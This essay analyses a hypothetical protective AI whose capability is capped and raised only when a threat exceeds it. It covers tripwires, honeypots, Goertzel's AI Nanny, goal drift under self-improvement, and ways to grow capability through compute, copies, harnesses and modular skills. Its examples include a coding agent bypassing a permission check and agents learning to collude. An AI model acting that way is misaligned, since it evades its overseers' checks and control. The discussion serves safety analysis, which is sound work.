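# Protective AI Systems That Grow Only When a Threat Exceeds Their Ability

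## What a threat-triggered guardian is and where the idea comes from

A threat-triggered guardian is a hypothetical AI system that protects people from catastrophes and becomes more capable only when it faces a threat it cannot otherwise handle. Its operators normally hold its ability at a fixed level, let it grow when such a threat appears, and reduce it again once the threat has passed. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody appears to have published a complete design. Its elements appear separately in proposals for protective AI, formal models of attack and defence, AI companies' safety policies (some of which contain emergency clauses), and older emergency systems unrelated to AI.

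Suppose a guardian defends a country's electricity grid against computer attacks. For years it handles the usual intrusions by spotting stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and repairing software flaws within minutes. Then an attack program appears that rewrites itself faster than the guardian can write repairs. The guardian detects this and calculates that it will lose the grid in about three days. A stronger version of the guardian might find the flaw in time. The operators have those three days to decide whether they want one, build it, and check whether it still works for them.

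### One round of the cycle

The design has six steps: cap, detection, authorization, growth, action and return. The first is the *capability cap*, a default limit on what the guardian can do. For the grid guardian, the cap might be a fixed allowance of computing power and a ban on retraining.

An *outward tripwire* is a test on the outside world that signals a threat beyond the guardian's ability and so permits growth. A *false alarm* occurs when the tripwire goes off but no threat exceeds that ability. How early the tripwire goes off matters as much as whether it is right. *Warning time* is the period from the first detectable sign of a threat to the point after which nobody can stop the harm, and a slow tripwire uses up part of it before anyone knows about the threat.

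A tripwire only raises the question of whether the guardian should grow. *Authorization* is the decision, by people or an institution, that an upgrade may go ahead. An *upgrade* here means any change that lifts the guardian above its cap, from more computing time to a newly trained model. The definition must be this broad because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, AI systems gain capability through tools, memory and the way engineers combine several agents, as well as through better models. If operators counted only retraining as an upgrade, new tools could take the guardian well past its cap without authorization.

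Growth also raises the question of *alignment*, the fit between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its makers intended. *Successor alignment* means ensuring and checking that the upgraded or replacement guardian still has the intended goals. It isn't a separate step in the cycle because it has to happen during growth, while the attack continues. Engineers could avoid some of the pressure of working during an attack with a *prepared successor*, a stronger system that they build and test before any emergency and keep switched off until one occurs.

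In the action step, the stronger guardian finds the flaw and closes it. The operators then try to bring it back under the cap. By then they have good evidence that only the uncapped system could save the grid, which makes it harder to give up.

### Tripwires that face inward and outward

The word "tripwire" is familiar in AI safety from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it serves nearly the opposite purpose. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes a tripwire as a test run on the AI system itself, without its knowledge, that shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. The test can examine the system's behavior, its abilities or the content of its processing. Builders can add a "honey pot", a planted temptation that only a misbehaving system would take. Such a test is an *inward tripwire*, which stops the guardian if it grows unexpectedly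 or behaves badly.

A guardian that grows on demand would need both kinds of tripwire, and in an emergency they would conflict. While engineers upgrade the grid guardian, a tripwire on its abilities detects that its skills are rising fast, which is what Bostrom wanted such a tripwire to catch. The engineers must then either switch the tripwire off or reset it for a system whose normal behavior they have never observed, and with a blackout three days away, everyone is impatient. Bostrom warned that a tripwire is only as useful as the reaction to it, and that managers who are impatient for progress and simply restart the system gain no safety.

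AI companies already use something close to the inward kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition of "capability threshold" from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a level of ability that signals higher risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. The definition does not make an outside threat a reason for a stronger model. For systems that improve themselves, *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a finer check for drift away from the intended goals over successive rounds of improvement, which learns from calibration data how much drift should raise an alarm.

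### Why cap a guardian, and why not for good

The main reason to limit a protective system's growth is that each upgrade may change the system's goals. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. In one example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, finishes its task and earns a high score. It stores the workaround as a reusable skill, and a later model that trains on the agent's work learns to do the same. The paper uses "intent drift" for successive updates that move a system's priorities away from its intended goals, and "safety-property erosion" for the weakening of a constraint while task performance improves. The experiments it reviews show the components of drift but do not by themselves establish that drift accumulates from update to update.

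Some recent experiments come closer. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a multi-agent test in which initially cautious agents began colluding after they saw collusion succeed for the group in the first round. By the third round, every agent colluded. The results of *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) look more reassuring, since the models kept using the same vocabulary of values through long runs of self-modification, but they judged their own progress poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed itself over 101 rounds, and a blind judge could not tell the new version from the previous one at any of 20 sampled steps. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better. During an emergency, operators could therefore put little weight on a guardian's report that it had improved, or on its continued talk of protecting people.

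There is a simple piece of bookkeeping behind the cap as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as $G$, so that a change from one configuration to the next gives

$$\Delta G = \Delta C_{\rm AI} - \Delta C_{\rm control}.$$

The equation is an identity and proves nothing about the real world, but it shows that an upgrade widens the gap unless the operators' means of control improve by as much as the guardian does. Operators can prepare for this only so far in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting capability thresholds for present and near-future models as feasible, but says it is difficult to foresee which protections will suit capabilities far beyond them. With a cap, operators are at least still using the system that people tested.

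The trouble with a permanent cap is that attackers do not observe one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the contest with an equation for the attacker's capability $a$:

$$\dot{a} = a(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \delta).$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the attacker's capability would grow if nothing held it back, $\delta$ is the rate at which it decays without upkeep, $P$ is the defender's stock of prevention, and $\theta$ is how strongly prevention discourages growth. If $P$ stays fixed, the bracket is constant, and the attacker's capability grows exponentially when $\mu e^{-\theta P}$ is larger than $\delta$ and dies away when it is smaller. According to the monograph, no fixed defence is enough permanently, however large, except against dangers that the defender can remove outright, which stay removed however strong the attacker becomes.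 In its model, attackers also open new weaknesses as their capability rises, so the defender has to keep adding prevention.

This is a formal model of financial systems and cannot be used to estimate how fast real attackers improve, but the exception is still worth applying to the guardian. If engineers can physically disconnect the grid's safety switches from every outside network, they remove one route to disaster without making anything smarter. A cap looks untenable only against threats that keep changing and that nobody can remove this way.

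A rival AI system is the clearest example of such a threat. *Superintelligence 13* says that methods for limiting an AI's capability seem mostly to delay the problem, and leave the controlled system "to be overtaken by some other unconstrained AI" once someone else is less careful. It adds that this may be too gloomy, because a limited AI might still help people reach a more stable situation first.

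### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The closest predecessor of the threat-triggered guardian is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The Nanny was meant to give humanity more time before the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. It would be an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities like a person's, but only mildly superhuman, by which Goertzel meant roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a massive number of robots.

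Most of the design consists of preset goals. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly changing its own general intelligence. It would prevent technologies that threatened its work, and help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions. It would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

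Goertzel based the case on five premises. First, halting technological progress is impracticable. Second, progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less and less skill and money. Third, people grow less able to monitor that progress. Fourth, a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel called the fifth premise a value judgment and the other four likely but uncertain. He returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) and widened the Nanny's purpose. It might delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or might hold it off forever.

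One complaint that Goertzel answered in the essay bears directly on a capped guardian. If someone creates a technology smarter than the Nanny, how will the Nanny recognize it and stop it in time? He replied that the Nanny is by hypothesis much smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

The comparison with chimps is a fair answer as long as the Nanny is supervising only humans. A supervisor who understands every project better than its makers do will probably notice the dangerous one early. But the answer assumes that the Nanny catches every rival while it is still a human project. If a laboratory hides its work well enough to build a system as capable as the Nanny, or if two projects finish at about the same time, the Nanny faces an equal and the comparison no longer applies. One commenter on the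 essay expected several human-level systems to arrive close together, with no guarantee that the Nanny would be the strongest.

Goertzel came near to conceding the point himself when he answered a different worry. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI system will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied only to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and so not to the Nanny, unless someone evaded its defences and built a competitor (or it met alien minds). For a threat-triggered guardian, this exception is the main case, because a rival of equal strength is one of the things that would trigger its growth. Once such a rival appears, the guardian no longer has the advantage that was Goertzel's reason for not fearing that it would seek power.

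His critics mostly disputed the fourth premise, that a Nanny is easier to build. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote on the risks of advanced AI, argued that building a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems posed by a safe, fully self-improving AI. Because the Nanny runs the world, a mistake in its goals would be a mistake in how the world is run. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from the essay to an online forum, Vladimir Nesov judged the Nanny even harder to build than the unrestricted version, because the same difficulties apply and its makers also want it to grant one specific wish.

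Another participant there, posting as jimrandomh, had a more mixed view of the cap itself. He thought a temporary ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard, but only for a short period of development and testing. A capped AI in full control of the world has most of the dangers of an uncapped one. Its goals can shift even if nobody upgrades it, because the world changes and so do the concepts it uses to interpret the world. This somewhat weakens the case for capping, since a cap removes only one source of drift.

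Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) partly defend the Nanny in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They distinguish four levels of intelligence for it. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a system that relies more on vast stored knowledge than on flexible thinking, the third is a police force of narrow AIs, and the highest is Goertzel's own version. They agree that the highest level brings back every problem of controlling a strong AI, but suggest that a weaker Nanny might find a "Goldilocks' path" on which it is strong enough to control dangerous research and weak enough for people to control it. This is perhaps the best argument in the older literature for capping a guardian's intelligence, and it is also a reason not to let the guardian grow in response to a threat. A guardian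 that does so may become too strong to control when its operators have least time to check it.

### What people have proposed and what they have not

Goertzel supplied the cap, an inhibition on rapid change, and a handover to something stronger. But his handover depends on a date. He accepted that if researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, everyone would wait out the remaining 180. He suggested only in passing that, if the 200 years brought no solution, the Nanny could be relaunched with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. The LessWrong wiki entry on Nanny AI comes a little closer to a trigger, since it lets the delay end after a set time, when "predetermined conditions are met", or never, but it doesn't specify the conditions. In both texts, meeting the condition would end the guardian's job rather than make the guardian grow so that it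 could continue.

Other parts of the cycle exist separately. Inward tripwires have been in the literature since at least Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" concerns the pace of an AI's self-improvement. Gong and colleagues discuss independent verification and authorization of updates, and recovery from bad ones, for self-improving AI in general. No published proposal appears to connect an outward tripwire to the guardian's own growth, or to explain how the guardian would return to its cap afterwards. The 2011 forum discussion of that last step produced mainly a warning that temporary measures can persist. Richard Kennaway, another participant, gave the example of Britain's income tax, a temporary measure that Parliament has renewed every year since 1842.

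## When growing on demand is safer than a fixed cap or steady growth

The operators of a guardian could respond in three ways to the possibility of a threat above its cap. They could keep the cap fixed and hope that no such threat appears, raise the guardian's ability a little every few years to keep it ahead, or let it grow only when the outward tripwire goes off.

These policies carry different kinds of risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in some condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the example of a patient with heart disease, who runs a small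 risk every day without surgery and a much larger one on the day of the operation. A fixed cap is like refusing the operation, and growth on demand is like waiting for the heart attack before operating.

### A model of the three policies

A small model shows when waiting is the better choice. All its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often such threats will occur or how often upgrades will go wrong.

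If threats above a fixed cap arrive at random, with 0.5 expected over 100 years, the chance that none arrives in that time is $e^{-0.5}$. Any one of them defeats a guardian with that cap, so the guardian fails with probability $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%.

Under steady growth, engineers make one careful upgrade every five years, twenty in all. Each has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned guardian. If the upgrades keep the guardian ahead of every threat, misalignment is the only way to fail, and the probability of failure is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

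For growth on demand, let $s$ be the chance that growth arrives in time. A rushed upgrade has a 10% chance of misalignment, because engineers have less time to check it. One false alarm per century, on average, also leads to an upgrade, and the guardian returns to its cap each time. A real threat then ends in failure if growth comes too late, which has probability $1-s$, or if growth comes in time but produces a misaligned guardian, which has probability $0.1s$. Together these make $1 - 0.9s$. The expected number of failures over the century is

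$$0.5(1 - 0.9s) + 0.1,$$

where the last term is the false alarm's contribution. An expected number $x$ corresponds to a failure probability of $1 - e^{-x}$.

| Policy | Chance that growth arrives in time | False alarms per century | Chance of failure in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | n/a | n/a | 39% |
| Steady growth | n/a | n/a | 33% |
| Growth on demand | 0.8 | 1 | 21% |
| Growth on demand | 0.3 | 1 | 37% |
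| Growth on demand | 0.8 | 3 | 36% |

Growth on demand is safer than the fixed cap only if $s$ exceeds 0.22, and safer than steady growth only if $s$ exceeds about 0.44. Although a rushed upgrade here is five times as risky as a careful one, growing on demand can still be safer because the guardian attempts about 1.5 upgrades a century instead of 20.

That advantage disappears quickly as false alarms increase. With three per century, growth on demand at $s = 0.8$ is worse than steady growth, and $s$ would have to reach about 0.88 to match it. With four, growth on demand is worse than steady growth even if it always arrives in time.

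At $s = 0.8$ with one false alarm, growth on demand is the safest policy only if the expected number of real threats is between about 0.14 and 1.1 per century. If threats are rarer than that, the false alarm does more harm than the emergency upgrades prevent, so a fixed cap is safer. Steady growth is safer when threats are more common, assuming it can always keep the guardian ahead of them.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, offers a way to see why false alarms are so expensive. The model concerns a single decision to deploy a protective superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, when success would end all other risks of extinction. If the background risk is $b$ per year and safety work cuts the deployment risk by a proportion $a$ per year, it pays to wait until the deployment risk has fallen to

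$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With Binder's example values of 0.1% for $b$ and 10% for $a$, the threshold is about 1%. With 0.5 threats per century, $b$ is 0.5% and the threshold is about 5%.

In a real emergency, $b$ is very large, and operators who will otherwise lose the grid in three days should readily accept a 10% chance of a misaligned guardian. During a false alarm, they take the same 10% risk while $b$ is still only 0.5%, which is a bad bet. It is even worse than the formula implies, because Binder assumes that a successful deployment permanently removes the background risk, whereas this guardian returns to its cap.

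### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the twenty careful upgrades fail independently of one another. If the engineers' method of aligning successors instead works every time or fails every time, with a 2% chance that it fails, steady growth carries a total risk of 2%, not 33%. Growth on demand at $s = 0.8$ would then be riskier, because late growth alone gives it a failure risk of nearly 10%. But if small shifts in goals build up from one update to the next, later upgrades will be riskier than early ones, and steady growth could do worse than 33%. How upgrade failures are related may matter more to the choice between these two policies than anything in the table.

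The model also favors steady growth by assuming that it keeps the guardian ahead of every threat. If one threat in ten still got past the steadily growing guardian, the break-even value of $s$ would fall from 0.44 to about 0.32.

A flat 10% for every rushed upgrade is a simplification as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that is developing ever more capable AI, and writes the rate at which catastrophe arrives as

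$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the laboratory's best model and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it rises. The state hazard $h$ is the danger of operating a model at that level, and the step hazard $k$ is the danger of each unit of capability gained. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both hazards. In this hazard model, slowing development adds months of exposure to the state hazard but doesn't change the total step hazard, which depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

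That is a disadvantage for a guardian that keeps returning to its cap. At each alarm it has to grow through the same range of ability again, and it has to grow further as attackers improve over the century. A rushed upgrade in year 90 might therefore be much more dangerous than one in year 10. Steady growth covers the range once, in small steps, with time to learn between them.

State hazard favors growth on demand. A steadily upgraded guardian spends decades at high capability, while one that grows on demand might spend only a few weeks there. In Gan's numerical scenario, the state hazard before any safety knowledge is about 1,200 times as high at the end of development as at the start. The scenario rests on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present its numbers as estimates. Still, if operating a very capable guardian is anything like that dangerous,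 the three-policy model makes steady growth look safer than it is, because it counts only the risk from upgrades.

The same scenario suggests how long careful checking might take. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months. A fivefold reduction, roughly the difference between a 10% and a 2% hazard, would take between six and seven months, but the grid operators have three days.

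Finally, the model weights all failures equally, though a misaligned guardian could do more lasting harm than the blackout it was meant to prevent. It also assumes that the guardian always returns to the cap successfully and that its goals never shift while it stays at the cap.

### Defenses on demand in biology

Many plants and animals face a similar choice. Biologists call a defense *constitutive* if the organism maintains it all the time and *inducible* if the organism produces it only after detecting a threat.

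*Facing the Green Threat* (Kruppert, Horstmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an inducible defense in a water flea that lives alongside the bladderwort, a carnivorous plant whose underwater traps suck in prey within about five milliseconds. Water fleas that grew up near the plant became shorter and slimmer, with wider projections at the sides. The plant caught one in forty of them, compared with one in ten of the fleas that had not been exposed to it before. The new shape took up to five days to develop, and fleas with it produced fewer offspring per brood, probably because the defense uses resources.

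Some water fleas can protect themselves during such a delay by changing their behavior, which is much faster than changing shape. In this experiment the two changes appeared together, but the idea still applies to the guardian. If it can isolate parts of the grid within minutes, it may gain enough time for the upgrade to arrive, which would raise $s$.

Harvell (1990) concluded in *The evolution of inducible defence*, a review of defenses against parasites, that four conditions favor defense on demand. The threat should come and go unpredictably, reliable cues should signal it, and the defense should be burdensome. Defending only on demand should also provide "camouflage", because parasites adapt more slowly to a defense they seldom meet.

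A guardian seems to meet most of these conditions. Threats above its cap are rare, and permanent high capability is undesirable if it brings a continuing risk of misalignment. Attackers also cannot practice against a stronger guardian before it exists. The guardian may lack a reliable cue for when to grow, however, because it has to recognize a danger that it cannot yet handle.

*Prevalence and Mechanisms of Dynamic Chemical Defenses in Tropical Sponges* (2015) describes a fifth requirement. Producing a chemical defense on demand can take days to weeks, and the organism must tolerate the tissue it loses in the meantime. A sponge often can, but a guardian's operators may not be able to tolerate their losses if the threat does irreversible harm the first time it succeeds.

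### How delay cancels the advantage

A slow response can be worse than having no ability to respond. Padilla and Adolph showed this in 1996 with a model summarized in *Environmental Tolerance, Heterogeneity, and the Evolution of Reversible Plastic Responses* (Gabriel, Luttbeg and colleagues, 2005). In the model, the environment switches at random between two states, and an organism can take a form suited to either. An organism that changes form to match its surroundings does so only after a delay. If the delay is long relative to the time between switches, this organism does worse than one that keeps the same form, even if the ability to change does not itself reduce its fitness.

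If a predator stays for ten days, an organism that needs four days to build its armor is protected for six of them, then carries useless armor for a while after the predator leaves. If the armor takes twelve days, the organism is unprotected the whole time the predator is there and still bears the burden of the armor afterwards. Similarly, if the guardian's upgrade finished after the grid had gone down, the operators would have taken the risk of misalignment for no benefit.

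Detection errors shorten the permissible delay. Badger and Adolph, in *Imperfect Detection, Lag Times and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, added them to the 1996 model and found that misreading the more common environment causes most of the harm, while misreading the rarer one has a fairly weak effect. For a guardian, the common environment is the one without a threat above its cap, so misreading it is a false alarm. This result applies only partly to the three-policy model, where a missed threat means certain failure and a false alarm carries a 10% chance of failure, so false alarms do more harm overall only when there are many more of them.

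An organism can also hesitate before it starts to build. Nishimura (2006), in *Inducible plasticity*, calculated the best waiting time after a predator appears as

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\mu_1 - \mu_2} - \frac{\tilde{E}}{c_2 - c_1}.$$

The defense lowers the organism's death rate from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ and changes its rate of energy use from $c_1$ to $c_2$. $\tilde{E}$ is the energy the organism would have left at the end if it began building at once. Waiting makes more sense when the defense requires a lot of energy or is weak, or when the predator may leave on its own. But the longer the defense takes to build, the shorter the best wait, and if building takes long enough, the organism should start immediately.

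This shows that $s$ and the number of false alarms are linked, though the three-policy model treats them as separate. If the guardian grows slowly, its operators have to start expanding it at the first sign of trouble, before they can tell whether the threat is real. That raises $s$ but also produces more false alarms. In the table, going from $s = 0.3$ with one false alarm to $s = 0.8$ with three lowers the chance of failure only from 37% to 36%. Faster growth or better early evidence would help much more than a more sensitive trigger.

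Another way to cope with delay is to specialize less. Padilla and Adolph's model only let the organism switch between two specialized forms. Gabriel and colleagues let both forms evolve in their model and found that, as delays lengthen, the two move toward a single generalist form between the extremes. The equivalent for a slow-growing guardian would be a higher everyday cap and a less extreme emergency version.

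### When a defense should stay on

In *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015) asked which kind of immunity gives a population the fastest long-term growth. In each generation of their model, an absent pathogen appears with probability $\alpha$ and a present one disappears with probability $\beta$. The pathogen is therefore present a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time, and its characteristic timescale is $-1/\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$ generations. Meeting the pathogen greatly reduces an organism's fitness if it is unprotected, and less so if it is protected. But maintaining protection also reduces fitness when the pathogen is absent, and better protection needs more upkeep.

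The best defense depends on how often threats occur and how long they last. Organisms do best with a fully active defense when pathogens are frequent or persistent, but with almost no upkeep and a response built up after infection when pathogens are rare and short-lived. Vertebrates build up such a response when a few specialized immune cells multiply. In the three-policy model, growth on demand likewise does worse than steady growth once threats become common enough. *The evolution of constitutively active humoral immune defenses in Drosophila populations* (2024) provides some experimental support, reporting that always-on defenses evolved in fruit flies under high parasite pressure.

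Threats that adapt to the defense also favor keeping it on. In *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016) simulated hosts whose induced response starts only after a delay, and parasites that evolve against them. The hosts came to rely more on permanent defense when the parasites evolved to escape detection, but the balance between permanent and induced defense did not change when the parasites evolved to survive the immune attack. An attacker who learns to avoid triggering the guardian's growth would therefore weaken the case for growth on demand more than one who learns to resist the stronger guardian.

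### Where the analogy breaks

Evolution works on populations, which can lose many members and recover. Mayer and colleagues found that their main results held in populations as small as a thousand, and that the boundaries between strategies blurred in smaller ones. But a country may have only one protective AI system, and a strategy that does well on average across a thousand water fleas could still be too risky for a single system that nobody can replace.

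The larger difference is that an organism's defense rarely acquires new goals. A water flea's altered shape may reduce the number of offspring it has, but the shape cannot start working for the bladderwort. Immune systems come closer, because they can injure the body they protect. Boots and Best (2018), in *The evolution of constitutive and induced defences to infectious disease*, found that highly virulent parasites typically select for stronger induced defenses, even when damage from the immune response leads to very high mortality. Cancers of the immune cells are perhaps the closest example of a defense with its own goals, but even they do not plan or conceal anything. The biological models measure the drawbacks of a defense in energy, lost offspring and damaged tissue. None of them includes the risk that a defense becomes more capable and then uses its new abilities for another purpose,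 which is the risk that the 2% and 10% in the three-policy model represent.

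## What the cap limits and how a guardian can grow

A guardian can become stronger in several ways, and its operators can limit each separately. They can restrict how long the guardian works on a problem, how many copies of it run, which tools and systems it can use, which skills it has, and whether anyone may retrain or replace the underlying model. In the comparison of the three policies, an upgrade was treated as one event with one level of risk.

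These limits affect different kinds of ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, distinguish a model's *reach* (which tasks it can solve at all) from its *reliability* (how often it solves a task within its reach) and its *efficiency* (how much computation a solution takes). A grid guardian that finds the right repair one time in ten needs more reliability, and running it repeatedly may be enough. If it never finds the repair, it needs more reach, which is harder to add in three days.

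The table lists the ways to grow, starting with the one that changes the system least. The speeds are rough estimates for the grid example.

| Way to grow | What changes | How fast | New alignment risk | Can operators undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing time | How long the same model works | Minutes to start, hours or days to help | Long runs that nobody has tested | Yes, by restoring the limit |
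| More copies | How many copies of the model run | Minutes to hours, with spare chips | Copies may collude or repeat one error | Yes, if they can find every copy |
| New tools or permissions | What the model can use and alter | Minutes for a permission, days for new software | Bad decisions do more damage | They can withdraw access, but not always its effects |
| Unlocked skills | Which parts of the model are active | Minutes, if the part already exists | Dangerous knowledge becomes usable | Mostly, unless the guardian has stored the knowledge elsewhere |
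| Further training | The model's learned parameters | Hours to weeks | Goals and safeguards may shift | Yes, if they kept the old version |
| A new successor | The whole model | Months | Its goals may be wrong from the start | Only if it lets them switch back |

### Computing time alone

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so operators can limit a guardian's computing time by giving it a token budget for each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, without any retraining, lengthened the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of a hacking task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

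Longer attacks show the same pattern. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not leveled off. In a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which is closer to a power grid, the most recent models, from early 2026, still completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average.

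Each further gain in success rate takes more computation than the last. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds five percentage points, going from 50% to 70% takes four doublings, or 16 times the computation, and reaching 90% takes 256 times the original amount.

Extra computation also uses up warning time. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, one copy of the guardian would write about 26 million tokens in three days. A 50-million-token run might still fit, because these budgets also count text that the model reads, and it reads faster than it writes. But even if the operators raised the limit within minutes, they could spend most of the three days waiting to learn whether it had helped.

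Extra computation hardly helps on some tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, rose by only 0.3 points, even though the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

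That should favor a guardian that can try its repairs on a copy of the grid's software. But *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares offensive and defensive security agents, gives some reason to doubt this. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded more often as their budgets grew. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate security incidents, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. If this pattern holds more widely, an attacker gains more from extra computing time than a guardian does. However, BOTS v1 is only one defensive benchmark, and it tests investigating attacks rather than writing repairs.

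Using more computation when a model runs can partly replace training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to make up the difference. MIRI also found that performance eventually leveled off for models from every period it examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given amount of running computation. Performance on AISI's network attack had not leveled off at 100 million tokens, so the ceiling probably depends a good deal on the task.

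Giving the guardian more computing time is the mildest form of growth because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Even so, the operators' evidence about its behavior may not apply to longer runs. If they tested it only on two-hour problems, they have never seen what it does twelve hours into a problem it is failing to solve.

### Copies, tools and permissions

Operators can also spend extra computation on more copies. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

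$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each copy has a $p = 0.1$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty copies succeeds is about 88%. If $p = 0$, that chance is zero however many copies run. Adding copies is therefore a much better way to make a guardian reliable at tasks it sometimes completes than to extend the range of tasks it can complete. Copies also help less than this calculation implies, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

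Someone or something must also pick out the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Repetition added about 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Running separate attempts in parallel worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model's actions change a lasting environment. A power grid is such an environment, so twenty copies cannot each try a different repair on it. They can watch different substations or work on simulations, which is useful but limited.

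Copies bring a new alignment risk because a group can behave in ways its members would not alone. The cautious agents described earlier, for example, learned to collude. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in 2023, writing that the abilities of many models working together could be hard to predict.

Changing a model's harness, the software that connects it to its task, can matter even more than adding extra copies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which a model explores unfamiliar games and works out their rules. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran the same model with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

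| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

A spending cap would not have limited this growth, because the better harness cost less to run. Even within the standard harness, maximum effort cost less in total than low effort and scored far higher. Operators who want to cap a guardian's ability therefore have to freeze its surrounding software as well as its budget.

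They also have to decide whether a guardian may write its own software, because one that can run code can build tools that aren't on its approved list. When ARC Prize gave the same model a place to run code, it built game simulators, search programs and planners for itself, and in longer runs small software libraries. ARC Prize saw no sign that the model tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment where the code ran.

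Permissions are simpler to understand. A grid guardian that can only read security records can give bad advice, while one that can open circuit breakers can cause a blackout. Even if both have the same goals and skills, the second needs to be much better aligned before anyone should rely on it.

### Skills that operators can switch back on

Some recent methods let developers put a skill in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add small groups of artificial neurons to every layer of a language model, one group for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology group to predict the next word, but training changes mostly or only the virology group. Deleting that group removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts. The method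 builds on work such as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which also confined chosen knowledge to removable parameters.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the modules worked well together when all four were on. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gave 16 possible configurations.

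A grid guardian could keep its knowledge of attack methods in such a module. Its operators would leave the module out on ordinary days and attach it when they needed the guardian to attack its own repairs. They could test both versions in advance, which is an advantage over training during an emergency. But testing becomes harder with more modules, because each one doubles the number of configurations, and ten modules would give 1,024.

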